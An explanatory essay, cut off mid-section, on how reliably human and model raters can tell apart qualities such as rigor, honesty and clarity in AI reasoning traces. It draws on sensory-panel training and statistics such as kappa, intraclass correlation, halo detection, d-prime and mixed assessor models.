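# Can raters reliably tell apart subtle qualities of reasoning in model outputs?

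## What it means for raters to tell qualities of reasoning apart

People who build and test AI systems often want to know how well a system reasons, not only whether its answers are correct. They ask raters, who may be people or other language models ("model judges"), to score its output separately for qualities such as rigor, honesty or clarity, called attributes. Raters often read a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes on the way to its answer. The scores are useful only if raters can perceive these attributes and tell them apart, and it is not obvious that they can.

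Consider a short invented trace on whether 97 is a prime number:

> 97 is odd, so 2 does not divide it. Its digits add up to 16, which is not a multiple of 3, so 3 does not divide it. It does not end in 0 or 5, so 5 does not divide it. A two-digit number that clears all of these tests has no factors left to find. Therefore 97 is prime.

The answer is right, but the fourth sentence is false. The number 91 passes the same tests even though it is 7 times 13. If 91 replaced 97 and the digit sum were corrected, the trace would read just as smoothly but reach a wrong answer. To be valid, the reasoning only needs to check 7 as well, since every composite number below 121 has a prime factor no larger than 7.

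To score this trace low on rigor, a rater has to ask whether a sentence that sounds like a well-known rule is true. The confident prose doesn't prompt that question, and a rater who looks up the answer first has a reason to read less carefully. A rater who finds the fault then has to mark it without lowering the clarity score, because the trace is easy to follow.

Rigor here is how well the earlier steps of an argument justify each new one. Honesty is how closely what an answer leads the reader to believe matches what the model's own reasoning or evidence supports. An answer can be honest without being rigorous. If the model had written "I have not tried 7, but 97 is probably prime", its argument would be no more rigorous, but its answer would be honest. If it had told the user that it had tried every possible factor, the answer would be dishonest, whether or not the model meant to mislead.

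AI developers use such ratings in several ways. In training from human feedback, raters score or compare outputs and developers train the model to produce more like the ones that score well, so if raters mistake fluency for rigor, the training rewards fluency. In rubric scoring, raters apply a written list of criteria. Language models now do much of this scoring, and *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) counts judging other models' outputs among the standard roles of a model in evaluation. Evaluators also use ratings to compare systems on tasks that have no answer key. Finally, people responsible for oversight read traces for signs that a model is doing something it should not, and they may miss a warning if they overlook a step.

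### Five questions in place of one

Whether raters can tell qualities of reasoning apart is really five questions:

1. Repeatability: does a rater give the same trace the same score when it comes round again unannounced?
2. Discrimination: do a rater's scores differ between traces that differ?
3. Agreement: do different raters give the same labels, or put the traces in the same order?
4. Attribute separation: do the scores on two attributes carry different information?
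5. Validity: does the score track the quality it is named after?

Much of this list comes from sensory science, where companies train panels of tasters to serve as measuring instruments. *Sensory analysis*, a guideline from the British standards body BSI on monitoring such panels, covers repeatability, the ability to tell samples apart, freedom from bias and agreement between members.

A rater can pass any one of these and fail another. Someone who gives every trace 7 out of 10 for rigor produces perfectly repeatable scores but does not discriminate between traces. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980), a review of how psychologists had judged the quality of rating data, distinguishes "restriction of range", where scores bunch around any point of the scale, from central tendency, where they bunch around the midpoint. A rater who finds nearly everything excellent is as uninformative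 as one who finds nearly everything average, but a check for midpoint scores alone would miss the first.

Raters can just as easily tell traces apart without agreeing with each other. Suppose one rater marks traces down for skipped steps and another for unstated assumptions. Each gives a wide range of scores and repeats them a month later, but the two rank the traces differently.

Suppose both raters score rigor and clarity by how much they liked the trace as a whole. They may agree closely on each attribute, but their scores don't separate the two, because the rigor and clarity columns hold the same information.

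Scores for two qualities can differ and still be invalid. A panel might award rigor points for equations and clarity points for short sentences. The trace about 97 would then get a higher rigor score if somebody rewrote its divisibility tests in algebraic notation, even if they left the false sentence in place.

Studies most often report agreement, but high agreement does not establish the other four. Sachdeva and Boudol give an example from hate speech rather than reasoning. Nine language models rated social media comments on ten survey items. They agreed well on the item about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement beyond chance for any number of raters) of 0.758. Yet they did not use that item's response options as an ordered scale. Each step up, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree", should require a more extreme comment than the step below it, but the estimated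 steps for this item were in no consistent order.

Meeting one of the five also does not require meeting those before it. If a rater's scores vary from day to day around the right value, repeatability is poor, but an average of many such scores can still be valid.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters read the same 100 traces and flag those that contain an unjustified step. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of traces on which they made the same decision. The trouble is that two people flagging at random would also agree some of the time, and if flags are rare they would agree most of the time, because both would usually leave a trace unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

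kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what two raters with these flagging rates would reach if their decisions had nothing to do with each other. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 at perfect agreement. In this first table each rater flags 10 traces, and they have 5 of those in common:

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
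| A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A does not flag | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 90 of 100 traces: both flag 5 and both pass 85. Each rater flags 10% of the traces, so by chance both would flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% and both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, for a chance agreement of 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

In the next table each rater flags 50 traces, and they have 45 in common:

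| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| A does not flag | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Observed agreement is again 90%. Chance agreement is now 25% + 25% = 50%, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

Both tables could come from the same pair of raters, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the second pair is better. Suppose two raters are each right about 95% of the time, on faulty and sound traces alike, and make their mistakes independently. If about 5 traces in 100 are faulty, they will produce, on average, the table with a kappa of 0.44. If half are faulty, they will produce the one with 0.80. The raters are equally skilled in both cases, and kappa differs only because of the base rate, the share of traces that have the fault.

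The low figure still matters to anyone acting on a single flag. In the batch with few faults, about half of each rater's flags are false alarms, compared with about 5% in the balanced batch.

The effect can be larger in practice. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who judged whether each of 60 dogs should breed, based on its left eye. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18 because 52 of those agreements were "yes" and one was "no". When Kowalska and colleagues kept the seven disagreements but split the agreements 27 to 26, kappa rose to 0.77.

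Some statisticians prefer an adjusted kappa that ignores the base rate (twice the observed agreement, minus 1). It gives 0.80 for both of the tables above, so it hides the difference in how informative a flag is. Kowalska and colleagues recommend using such figures to help interpret kappa, not to replace it. They also suggest reporting agreement separately for each category, which for the dogs was 94% on "yes" and 22% on "no". This seems right for faults in reasoning, because the rare category is usually the one that matters. Because kappa depends on the base rate, a kappa from a test set with faults planted in half its traces cannot substitute for the kappa the same raters would reach on ordinary output.

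Kappa in this form suits yes-or-no labels. For scores on a scale, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Here, that is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between traces. The "consistency" version ignores a constant gap between raters, while the "absolute agreement" version counts it as disagreement. If one rater gives three traces 4, 6 and 8 and another gives them 2, 4 and 6, consistency is a perfect 1 and absolute agreement is 0.67.

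The gap in that example is severity, a rater's steady tendency to score lower than other raters. It is one of the less harmful faults, because an analyst who knows the size of the gap can add it back, whereas adding a constant can't reconcile two raters who rank the traces differently. Saal and colleagues found researchers defining severity against a true score, which they didn't have, or against the midpoint of the scale, which assumes that average performance falls there. Comparing raters with one another avoids both problems, but it can't show that a whole panel is too harsh.

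### What averaging repairs

The standard remedy for noisy raters is to use more of them. If r is the correlation between two single raters' scores, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability R of the average of k such raters:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single rater's reliability, r, is 0.33, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.60. Eight raters bring it just under 0.80, nine bring it to 0.82, and nineteen are needed to reach 0.90. A panel's average can therefore be reliable even when each rater alone is weak, though the last gains require many more raters.

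The formula treats raters as interchangeable and any differences between their ratings as random noise. *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* (2000) disputes this, arguing that raters differ systematically, so the correlation between them can be higher or lower than the reliability it is supposed to estimate. If two consistent raters attend to different real faults, their ratings will correlate weakly even though neither rater is noisy.

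For ratings of reasoning, it is more worrying when raters' scores correlate because the raters share a mistake. Averaging reduces independent noise but not shared bias. Suppose that 11% of the variance in each rater's rigor scores comes from rigor, 22% from a shared liking for long traces, and 67% from independent noise. Any two raters then correlate at 0.33, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of nine raters a reliability of 0.82. But that average correlates with actual rigor at only about 0.52. Even an infinitely large panel, with a reliability of 1, would reach only 0.58, because two-thirds of the variance the raters share comes from their liking for long traces.

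The percentages are made up, but a real study found that raters favor length. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a forecasting tournament in which averaged human ratings of written rationales correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the rationales' word count, even though length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of individual forecasts.

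### Halo

Length bias can distort the scores for a single attribute, while halo distorts the relation between attributes because a rater's general impression affects the scores for specific ones. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) describes three ways halo can arise. A rater may let an overall impression influence every score, let one conspicuous feature dominate, such as a confident tone in a reasoning trace, or not understand how the attributes differ. A better definition of rigor might fix the third problem, but it would probably do little for a rater who understands the definition and is still swayed by a good impression.

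All of these make attributes correlate, so researchers have often used the correlation as the test for halo, but it does not prove halo. Suppose rigor and clarity scores correlate at 0.7 across a set of traces. Models may tend to state an argument more clearly when they have worked it out more completely. The two qualities would then correlate in the traces themselves, and even a rater with no halo would give correlated scores. Psychologists call this "true" halo, to distinguish it from the "illusory" halo that raters add. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (Murphy and colleagues, 1993) considered the two so hard to separate that it proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

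A low correlation between ratings of two qualities does not show that raters can tell them apart. If the most rigorous traces in a set are also the hardest to read, rigor and readability are negatively correlated. The halo effect could raise the correlation between their ratings to about zero, which would look like perfect separation.

One way around the problem is to have different raters score different attributes. This prevents one person's impression from affecting every score, but Eckes and Jin point out that separate raters may still respond to the same feature of the text.

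Another way is statistical. The model that Eckes and Jin use assumes that the odds of a higher score depend on the quality of the performance, the difficulty of the attribute and the severity of the rater. It sorts raters into normal raters, for whom each attribute has its own difficulty, and halo raters, for whom all attributes have the same difficulty. A rater is therefore suspect for giving similar scores on attributes that, judging by other raters' scores, are not equally hard to do well on. In one of two sets of German examination essays, the model identified three of twelve raters as possible cases. But it fitted the data no better than a simpler model without halo, so the result doesn't establish that those three were halo raters. The method also can't help much where attributes are about equally difficult, since normal raters would then give similar scores too.

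Experiments are more direct. Saal and colleagues relay Nisbett and Wilson's argument that only an experiment can show halo in its strong form, where a general impression changes the score for an attribute that the rater had all the information to judge separately. Such an experiment is hard to run on employees, because nobody can change their competence while holding their charm fixed, but it is much easier with text. An experimenter could replace the false sentence in the trace about 97 with a valid one of the same length and plainness. If raters judge rigor and clarity separately, rigor scores should rise and clarity scores should stay the same. If clarity scores also rise, the repaired argument is affecting how raters judge the prose.

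## How sensory scientists build a tasting panel

Food companies that rely on tasters, like AI developers that rely on raters, need one person's 7 to mean roughly what another person's 7 means. Food companies usually solve this with a panel, a small group that a panel leader selects, trains and checks until its members score the same attributes of the same samples similarly. The international standard for this work is ISO 8586, *Sensory analysis — Selection and training of sensory assessors* (2023).

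### Describing a product and liking it

Sensory scientists typically have a trained panel describe products, and ask consumers, not the panel, which one is best. In *Descriptive sensory analysis and consumer preferences of bean sauces* (Byarugaba, Nabubuya and Muyonga, 2020), ten trained panelists at Makerere University in Uganda scored five sauces on 14 attributes, such as lumpiness and burnt aroma. Separately, 120 consumers rated how much they liked each sauce, from 1 ("dislike extremely") to 9 ("like extremely"). Byarugaba and colleagues then looked for attributes that predicted liking, and found that consumers preferred browner sauces and disliked lumps. This finding is tentative because five sauces are very few for an analysis of 14 attributes.

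Sipos, Nyitrai and colleagues (2021) write in *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* that decision makers tend to ask "Which is the best?", a question trained assessors cannot answer. A panel can at most measure attributes that matter to the decision, and the company still needs a consumer test before it launches the product.

One reason is that ten people with sharp senses who have spent weeks thinking about lumpiness don't taste a sauce the way a customer does. Da Silva, Magnani and colleagues (2025) note in *Preferred Attribute Elicitation (PAE) in the Sensory Descriptive Analysis of Foods* that trained panels can produce technical descriptions of things that consumers never consciously notice. Another reason is that a panel leader can't train people toward a correct amount of liking. Two panelists who disagree about how burnt a sauce tastes can both go back to a sample of burnt beans,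 but neither is wrong if they disagree about whether burnt beans are nice.

Researchers do mix measures of intensity and liking. Djekic, Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Review on characteristics of trained sensory panels in food science*, examined 179 trained panels from recent papers and found liking tests in 15% of the papers. Talens, Lago and colleagues (2024), in *Development of the lexicon, trained panel validation and sensory profiling*, built a panel to assess plant-based meatballs. They describe its scale as running from low intensity to very intense in their summary, but from "I dislike it extremely" to "I like it very much" in their account of the training. On the second scale, an 8 for juiciness could mean that the rater found the meatball very juicy, or that they found it dry and like dry meatballs.

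### Choosing the people

The steps in the ISO standard are to recruit candidates, screen their senses, train those who pass, and then select again. The standard advises against recruiting staff who are closely involved with the product, because they may bias the results. The panel leader, not the panelists, decides which tests to run, how to interpret the scores, and how much to tell the panel about the samples.

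Many candidates drop out along the way. Sipos and colleagues report a rough ratio from the previous edition of the standard, which calls for recruiting 40 candidates and selecting 20 to seat 10 panelists at every session. The extra panelists cover for absences and departures. They add that people in industry often think these numbers are impossible. Published panels do tend to start smaller. Talens and colleagues emailed more than 290 of their coworkers and ended up with eight panelists, four fewer than the minimum they say the 2023 edition recommends.

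Screening tests check whether candidates can perceive, order and describe what they will later score. DLG's *Practice guide for sensory panel training* (2017), which the German Agricultural Society wrote to explain the previous edition, gives pass marks for several of them. In a matching test, candidates taste or smell a set of coded samples. They then get at least twice as many samples of the same substances under new codes and match each to its original. Anyone who gets fewer than 80% right should not join the panel. In a ranking test, candidates put solutions in order of strength, and those who swap more than one neighboring pair are unsuitable for that type of work. In a vocabulary test, candidates smell 5 to 10 odors and describe them. The right name earns three points and a more general one earns two, so for cinnamon oil "cinnamon" would presumably score higher than "spice".

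These tests identify people who can't smell or taste properly, but they don't predict who will become a good panelist. Delompré, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory Evaluation of Effervescent Nutritional Supplements*, screened 23 people, and all passed. After four months of training, seven still did not score well enough to take part.

### Finding the words

The panel next needs a lexicon, an agreed list of attributes with a definition for each. *The Importance of Sensory Lexicons for Research and Development of Food Products* (Suwonsichon, 2019) says that the list must capture all the differences between products, and that each term must describe one thing, not overlap with the others and not express liking. "Delicious" fails because it expresses liking. "Creamy" is risky because one taster may mean thick and another fatty.

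Most panels draft the list by tasting. The supplement panel spent two one-hour sessions trying five products and writing down as many smell and aroma terms as they could. In two more sessions, they picked out the terms that distinguished the products and defined them. The final list had nine aroma terms, including "fresh orange", "mature orange" and "chemical orange", plus six tastes and mouth sensations that Delompré and colleagues had included from the start.

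A panel is unlikely to name differences it has never tasted, so the choice of samples matters. Suwonsichon describes a coffee lexicon whose makers used 105 coffees from 14 countries, in four batches. They drafted terms from 13 fairly similar coffees, then added more terms using 45 commercial coffees and 27 unusual ones. They used the last 20, which were again similar to one another, to check that the terms could describe small differences as well as large ones. The final list had 110 terms. Suwonsichon recommends treating a general lexicon as "initial" if its makers tried only a handful of samples.

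Some panels begin with ready-made reference samples instead. In *Sensory Lexicon and Major Volatiles of Rakı Using Descriptive Analysis and GC-FID/MS*, a study of the Turkish aniseed spirit, panelists spent five sessions smelling and tasting references that earlier research had linked to its flavor, then thirteen sessions with the spirit itself. This gives panelists a common vocabulary early, but it could also lead them to find what earlier researchers found.

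The first draft of the vocabulary usually contains terms that panelists can't tell apart. Members of the meatball panel did not understand how "compactness" differed from "firmness" and "cohesiveness". They kept firmness, dropped compactness and replaced cohesiveness with "fragility". The published definition may help explain the confusion, since a meatball that breaks easily scores high under it, the opposite of what "cohesiveness" suggests. Before the name changed, individual panelists' scores for the same product varied between sessions with standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.9 points on a nine-point scale. Afterward, no standard deviation exceeded 1.0. The panel also had further training at the same time, so the new name may not account for all of the improvement.

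A clear term can still be useless under the conditions of the test. The same panel removed "brightness" because panelists were wiping off the tomato sauce before tasting, which made the shine of the surface hard to judge.

### From "musty" to a number

People call both old books and wet cellars musty, so a score for "musty" says little about what the taster noticed. Chun, Chambers and Han (2020), in *Development of a Sensory Flavor Lexicon for Mushrooms*, had a panel of six break the word up. Each panelist first tasted a wide range of mushrooms alone and took notes. The panel leader then led a discussion in which they agreed on terms, defined them and made sure that no two terms described the same flavor. "Musty" became ten attributes, of which these are five:

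| Attribute | Definition | Reference samples and their scores |
|---|---|---|
| Dusty/papery | Dry, musty, papery | 2,3,4-trimethoxybenzaldehyde = 4.0 |
| Earthy/damp | Musty, damp, wet soil | Geosmin, 1,000 parts per million in water = 4.0; potting mix = 11.0 |
| Earthy/potato | Musty, dry soil, potato-like | 1,2,4-trimethoxybenzene solution = 7.0; baked potato peel = 10.0 |
| Leather (old) | Musty, like old book bindings | 2,3,4-trimethoxybenzaldehyde = 3.0 |
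| Moldy/damp | Musty, earthy, like a damp basement | 2,3,4-trimethoxybenzaldehyde = 3.0 |

The last column lists reference samples, which are fixed examples that show panelists what an attribute, or a point on its scale, is like. The scale runs from 0 (none) to 15 (extremely strong) in half-point steps. To score a broth for earthy/damp, a panelist looks for the smell of wet soil and compares its strength with the geosmin at 4 and the potting mix at 11. Broth from dried portobello mushrooms averaged 1.9, fresh portobello 1.5 and dried cloud ear 0.3. For this attribute, Chun and colleagues counted a gap of 0.3 or more as a real difference.

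Fresh black trumpet mushrooms scored 1.6 for earthy/potato and 0.0 for old leather, but dried ones scored 0.0 and 2.6. Drying had replaced one kind of mustiness with another, which a single "musty" score could not have shown.

The references have weaknesses, though. Every broth scored below 2 for earthy/damp, but the weakest reference is a 4, so panelists had no example in the part of the scale they used. One chemical is also the reference for three attributes. It has the same score for two of them, old leather and moldy/damp, so only their definitions distinguish them. The panel did score the two differently (dried chanterelle got 2.3 for old leather and 0.3 for moldy/damp), so the definitions seem to have been enough for these six people. A less experienced panel might have needed a separate reference, such as a piece of old leather.

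Looking for references can shorten a lexicon. In *Sensory guided selection criteria for breeding consumer-preferred sweetpotatoes in Uganda*, 21 people drafted a list of attributes in a four-day workshop, and presenting reference products to them helped reduce the number.

### Learning to score

The supplement panel learned to score in stages. Panelists first practiced matching unlabeled reference samples to the right terms. Next they ranked four or five samples by strength, and finally they scored samples on a 10 cm line with a reference sample at each end. A panelist who scores badly may have mixed up two attributes, be unable to tell strong from weak, or use the line differently from everyone else. This order lets the panel leader deal with these problems one at a time.

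When someone's scores still stand out, the panel leader has to correct them. In the bean sauce study, anyone whose scores were more than 10% away from the panel's average had to taste the samples and references again and adjust their scores, until the panel agreed. This assumes the average is right. If one panelist notices a faint burnt taste that the other nine miss, the procedure teaches that panelist to ignore it. References with fixed scores offer some protection, because they give the panel a standard other than its own average, but the reference for burnt aroma in this study had no fixed score.

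Such correction also makes later agreement less impressive. In the real evaluation, the bean panelists worked alone in booths and could not copy one another, but they had tasted the same sauces in training and could have remembered what the group had agreed on.

Real measurement should start only once the panel performs well enough. Delompré and colleagues held a rehearsal in which panelists scored three similar products, three times each, under test conditions. They kept the 16 people who could tell the products apart, repeat their own scores and agree with one another, using statistical checks that the next section explains. DLG advises checking whether the test or the choice of samples is at fault before excluding panelists with erratic scores. Many researchers appear to skip the rehearsal. Djekic and colleagues found that only about 12% of papers reported validating the panel's training.

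### Who sets the terms and the scale

Methods differ in how much they leave to the panel. da Silva and colleagues trace them back to the Flavor Profile of the 1950s, in which panelists agreed on a joint description and used no numbers. Quantitative Descriptive Analysis (QDA) followed in the early 1970s. QDA panelists still agree on terms in their own language, but each then scores alone by marking a point on a line. They use references only in training, not during the evaluation. The scores are meant for comparing products within a study, because people are thought to be better at judging differences than absolute amounts.

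The Spectrum method, from the late 1970s, aims at absolute scores. It encourages panels to use standard lexicons, and its scale runs from 0 to 15 in tenths, with reference samples that fix points along it. The scale is the same for every attribute, so a 5 for sweet should feel as strong as a 5 for bitter. Panelists need a lot of practice to score this way. In *Development of oil-based gels as versatile drug delivery systems for pediatric applications*, the Spectrum panel that described the flavor and texture of gels for children's medicines had received hundreds of hours of training.

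A scale that has to fit every food leaves only a narrow range for mild ones. Chun and colleagues used such a scale, so their mushrooms' scores bunched near the bottom. They still found differences, but suggested that future researchers might prefer a scale made for mushrooms, although that would make studies harder to compare.

The meaning of a score depends on the panel's references, so a bitterness score of 5 from the mushroom panel is not equivalent to a 5 from the supplement panel. The mushroom panel used five caffeine solutions as anchors, from 0.01% (a score of 2.0) to 0.06% (8.5). The supplement panel, which used QDA, had plain water at 0 and a 0.15% caffeine solution at 10.

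In free-choice profiling, tasters don't share a lexicon. As *The Sensory Space of Wines* describes the method, they write their own lists of terms without having to explain them. They have no training sessions, and the main restriction is that they must avoid words for liking. An analyst then uses statistics to align the tasters' separate pictures of how the products differ. If one taster's scores for "green" and another's for "sharp" rise and fall together across the wines, the analyst can treat the terms as related. The method is cheap, and nobody has to accept a distinction they can't perceive. But the analyst can only guess what "green" meant to the taster, and two different qualities that go together in these wines will look like one.

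### How much training panels get

da Silva and colleagues give 40 to 120 hours as the usual range for training a descriptive panel. The panels in this section had very different amounts:

| Product | Final panel | Preparation | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meatballs | 8 | 13 one-hour sessions over three months, including the final tests | Compare a new recipe with a commercial product on 14 attributes |
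| Supplements | 16 | One hour a week for four months, about 16 hours | Score the smell, taste and aftertaste of four drinks on 15 attributes |
| Bean sauces | 10 | Two 2-hour sessions a week for eight weeks, 32 hours | Score five sauces on 14 attributes |
| Mushrooms | 6 | 120 hours of general training and over 1,000 hours of testing experience | Develop 27 attributes and use them to score mushrooms and 27 broths |

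These figures measure different things. Da Silva and colleagues distinguish the hours it takes to train someone as a panelist from the hours a working panel needs for a new product. The mushroom panel's 120 hours were for training panelists, after which it needed only four 90-minute sessions to produce its basic lexicon. The supplement panel did everything in 16 hours and the bean panel in 32, both below the usual range, but each had to learn only one product.

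It is hard to say how long panelists typically train, because over 80% of the papers that Djekic and colleagues reviewed did not report it. Recommendations range from 10 hours to more than 100. Djekic and colleagues argue that panelists should train until they perform well enough, which seems right, since hours measure only how long people practiced.

Even a panel that passes its checks may not keep attributes fully separate. Delompré and colleagues had panelists score each drink with and without a nose clip, which blocks aroma without changing the sugar or sweeteners. Sweetness scores for three of the four drinks were about 0.5 to 0.7 points out of 10 higher without the clip. The researchers conclude that fruity aromas make a drink taste sweeter, but the scores alone can't rule out a form of halo effect, in which the drink tastes the same but the pleasant smell raises its sweetness score.

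## How sensory scientists test whether tasters can tell things apart

A trained panel may use its lexicon confidently and still fail to perceive some of what it describes. The panel leader can test this because they know what is in each cup. If two cups hold the same lemonade and a third holds a slightly sweeter one, the leader knows which cup is different, and tasters who can't perceive the extra sugar will pick it only as often as they would by guessing. Scores on a scale have no right answer, so panel leaders check how the scores vary across samples, tasters and repeats.

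### Odd one out, or sweetest of three

In a triangle test, a taster gets three coded samples, two of one product and one of another, and has to pick the odd one. In a three-alternative forced-choice test, the taster can get the same set of samples but is asked about a named attribute, such as which sample is the sweetest. Someone who guesses will be right a third of the time in either test.

Both tests force a choice, which avoids a weakness of yes-or-no questions. When asked "Is this sweeter than usual?", a taster who says yes readily will catch more of the sweet samples than a cautious taster with an equally good palate. Readiness to say yes doesn't matter when the taster must pick one of three cups. It does matter when raters flag faulty reasoning traces, because a strict rater flags more faults than a lenient one even if both perceive the same things.

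Naming the attribute makes the task much easier. Suppose perceived sweetness varies a little from sip to sip, so the two plain lemonades register as 4.2 and 5.6 and the sweeter one as 5.9. A taster looking for the sweetest correctly picks the 5.9. A taster looking for the odd one out has to find the two most alike, which are 5.6 and 5.9, and so wrongly picks the plain lemonade at 4.2.

### Measuring the distance between two products

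D-prime measures how far apart two products seem, in units of this sip-to-sip noise. At a d-prime of 1, the average difference in perceived sweetness equals the standard deviation of the noise. If a taster compared one cup of each lemonade, the sweeter one would seem sweeter about 76% of the time.

Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, gives the formulas that turn d-prime into an expected success rate. For the sweetest of three, it is

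P(correct) = ∫ φ(z − d′) Φ(z)² dz

where φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution and Φ(z) is the share of that curve below z. The first factor is the likelihood that the sweeter sample registers at z, and the second is the chance that both plain samples register below it. The integral adds this up over all values of z.

For the triangle test, it is

P(correct) = 2 ∫ φ(z) [Φ(a − b) + Φ(−a − b)] dz, for z from 0 upward, with a = √(2/3) × d′ and b = √3 × z

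Here z is the gap between the two identical samples. The two terms in square brackets are the chances that the odd sample lands far enough above or below them, respectively, for those two to remain the closest pair.

At a d-prime of 1, the formulas give 63% for the sweetest of three and 42% for the triangle test. The number of trials needed to tell these rates from guessing is approximately

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 √(p(1 − p))) / (p − p₀)]²

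where p is the expected success rate and p₀ is the guessing rate of one-third. The constant 1.645 sets the risk of mistaking lucky guesses for a real difference at 5%, and 1.282 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 90%. The triangle test needs about 277 trials and the sweetest-of-three test about 22. The gap is so wide because n depends on the square of the distance from the guessing rate, which is 8 percentage points in the triangle test and 30 in the other.

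Christensen advises against this approximation when software can do the exact calculation. When tasters pick the sweetest of three samples, the exact answer is 23. Exact calculations also show that adding a few trials can make a test weaker, because the number of right answers required for significance goes up in whole steps. In one of Christensen's examples, a triangle test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference with 297 trials, but only a 77% chance with 300.

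### What the question does to the result

If a panel leader runs 22 triangle tests with tasters whose d-prime is 1, the tasters have only about a 16% chance of reaching a significant result. The leader would probably conclude that they can't taste the difference, although the same tasters would probably have passed if asked to pick the sweetest cup.

The estimated share of people who can tell the difference also depends on the test. A common way to calculate it assumes that each person either perceives the difference every time or guesses every time. For the same tasters and lemonades, at a d-prime of 1, the estimated share of "discriminators" is 13% in the triangle test and 45% in the sweetest-of-three test.

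d-prime itself should not depend on the question, and an old experiment supports this. Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, had 18 employees of a poultry research institute sniff paper strips dipped in different concentrations of a scented chemical. On average they were right 47% of the time when they had to find the odd strip, 64% when they had to find the strongest and 66% when they had to find the weakest. After conversion to d-prime, the results nearly matched. A tenfold change in concentration was worth 3.9 units with the odd-one-out question and 3.6 with the others, which is not a significant difference. Estimates for single concentrations were noisier, so the match holds for the overall trend, not for every pair of strips.

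A failed test is weak evidence that people can't perceive something, even when the question names the attribute. In another of Christensen's examples, tasters get 4 out of 15 right in a three-alternative test, one fewer than guessing would produce on average, but the 95% confidence interval for d-prime still runs from 0 to 0.72. To show that raters can't tell two things apart, researchers have to decide beforehand how small a difference counts as none, then run enough trials to rule out anything larger.

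All of these figures rest on assumptions:

- Perceived strength follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both products, and the noise in one cup is independent of the noise in the next.
- The products differ in only one attribute.
- Tasters compare the samples in the way the formula supposes.
- Every trial has the same chance of success, which Christensen thinks is hardly ever plausible when tasters differ in ability.

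Frijters found that people's judgments were not independent of the order in which they sniffed the samples. In trials where they had to name the strongest of three identical strips, 43% chose the first one they sniffed and 20% chose the last. Frijters attributes this to the nose getting used to the smell. Testers therefore vary the order of samples so that each product comes first equally often.

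A test that names one attribute can miss a change in another. If the new lemonade is more bitter but no sweeter, tasters asked to pick the sweetest may find no difference, while a triangle test could detect one. The triangle test is therefore better when nobody knows what may have changed.

The odd-one-out question doesn't work well for reasoning traces. Unlike two cups of the same lemonade, which never taste exactly alike, two copies of a trace are identical, so a rater could find the odd one by matching words. If the three traces are about different problems, each is odd in some way. It makes more sense to use different problems, make sure exactly one trace contains an unjustified step, and ask raters which one it is.

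### Checking scores on a scale

Descriptive panels give scores, and a panel leader needs to know whether those scores vary for the right reasons. The usual tool is analysis of variance. It requires each rater to score each item at least twice, and treats every score as a sum:

score = overall mean + rater + item + (rater × item) + error

Each part answers a different question:

- The item part shows how well the panel as a whole discriminates between items.
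- The rater part shows whether some raters are more severe than others.
- The rater × item part, called the interaction, shows whether raters see different differences between the items. A large interaction means poor agreement.
- The error is the variation left when the same rater scores the same item again, so a small error means good repeatability.

Here are some invented rigor scores for four traces, with each rater's two scores for a trace side by side:

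| Rater | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 | Trace 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 3, 5 | 6, 6 | 8, 8 | 5.0 |
| B | 3, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 7 | 8, 6 | 5.5 |
| C | 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 5, 7 | 4.5 |
| Panel mean | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5.0 |

Raters A and B rank the traces in the same order on average, but B's scores cover half the range of A's. Rater C's scores cover the same range as B's, but C ranks trace 2 above trace 3, the opposite of A and B. The panel means don't show this disagreement because they are the same for both traces' rigor.

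Ordinary analysis of variance puts both of these problems into the interaction term. This is a drawback because an analyst can stretch B's scores to match A's but can't reconcile A's scores with C's that way.

The mixed assessor model separates them. As Kuznetsova and Brockhoff (2016), in *Tutorial for the SensMixed application*, write it, the score that rater i gives item j on occasion k is

Y_ijk = μ + a_i + ν_j + β_i x_j + d_ij + ε_ijk

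The terms μ, a_i, ν_j and ε_ijk are the overall mean, the rater, the item and the error, as before. The model splits the interaction into β_i x_j and d_ij. The value x_j is the panel's mean for the item minus the overall mean, so for the four traces it is −2, 0, 0 and 2. The slope β_i measures how much more or less the rater spreads out the items than the panel does. The rest of the interaction is d_ij, which is real disagreement.

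Applied to the table, the model gives these figures for each rater:

| Rater | Level | Slope | Disagreement | Repeat error | F for discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 1.50 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 26.7 |
| B | +0.5 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.75 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 12.0 |

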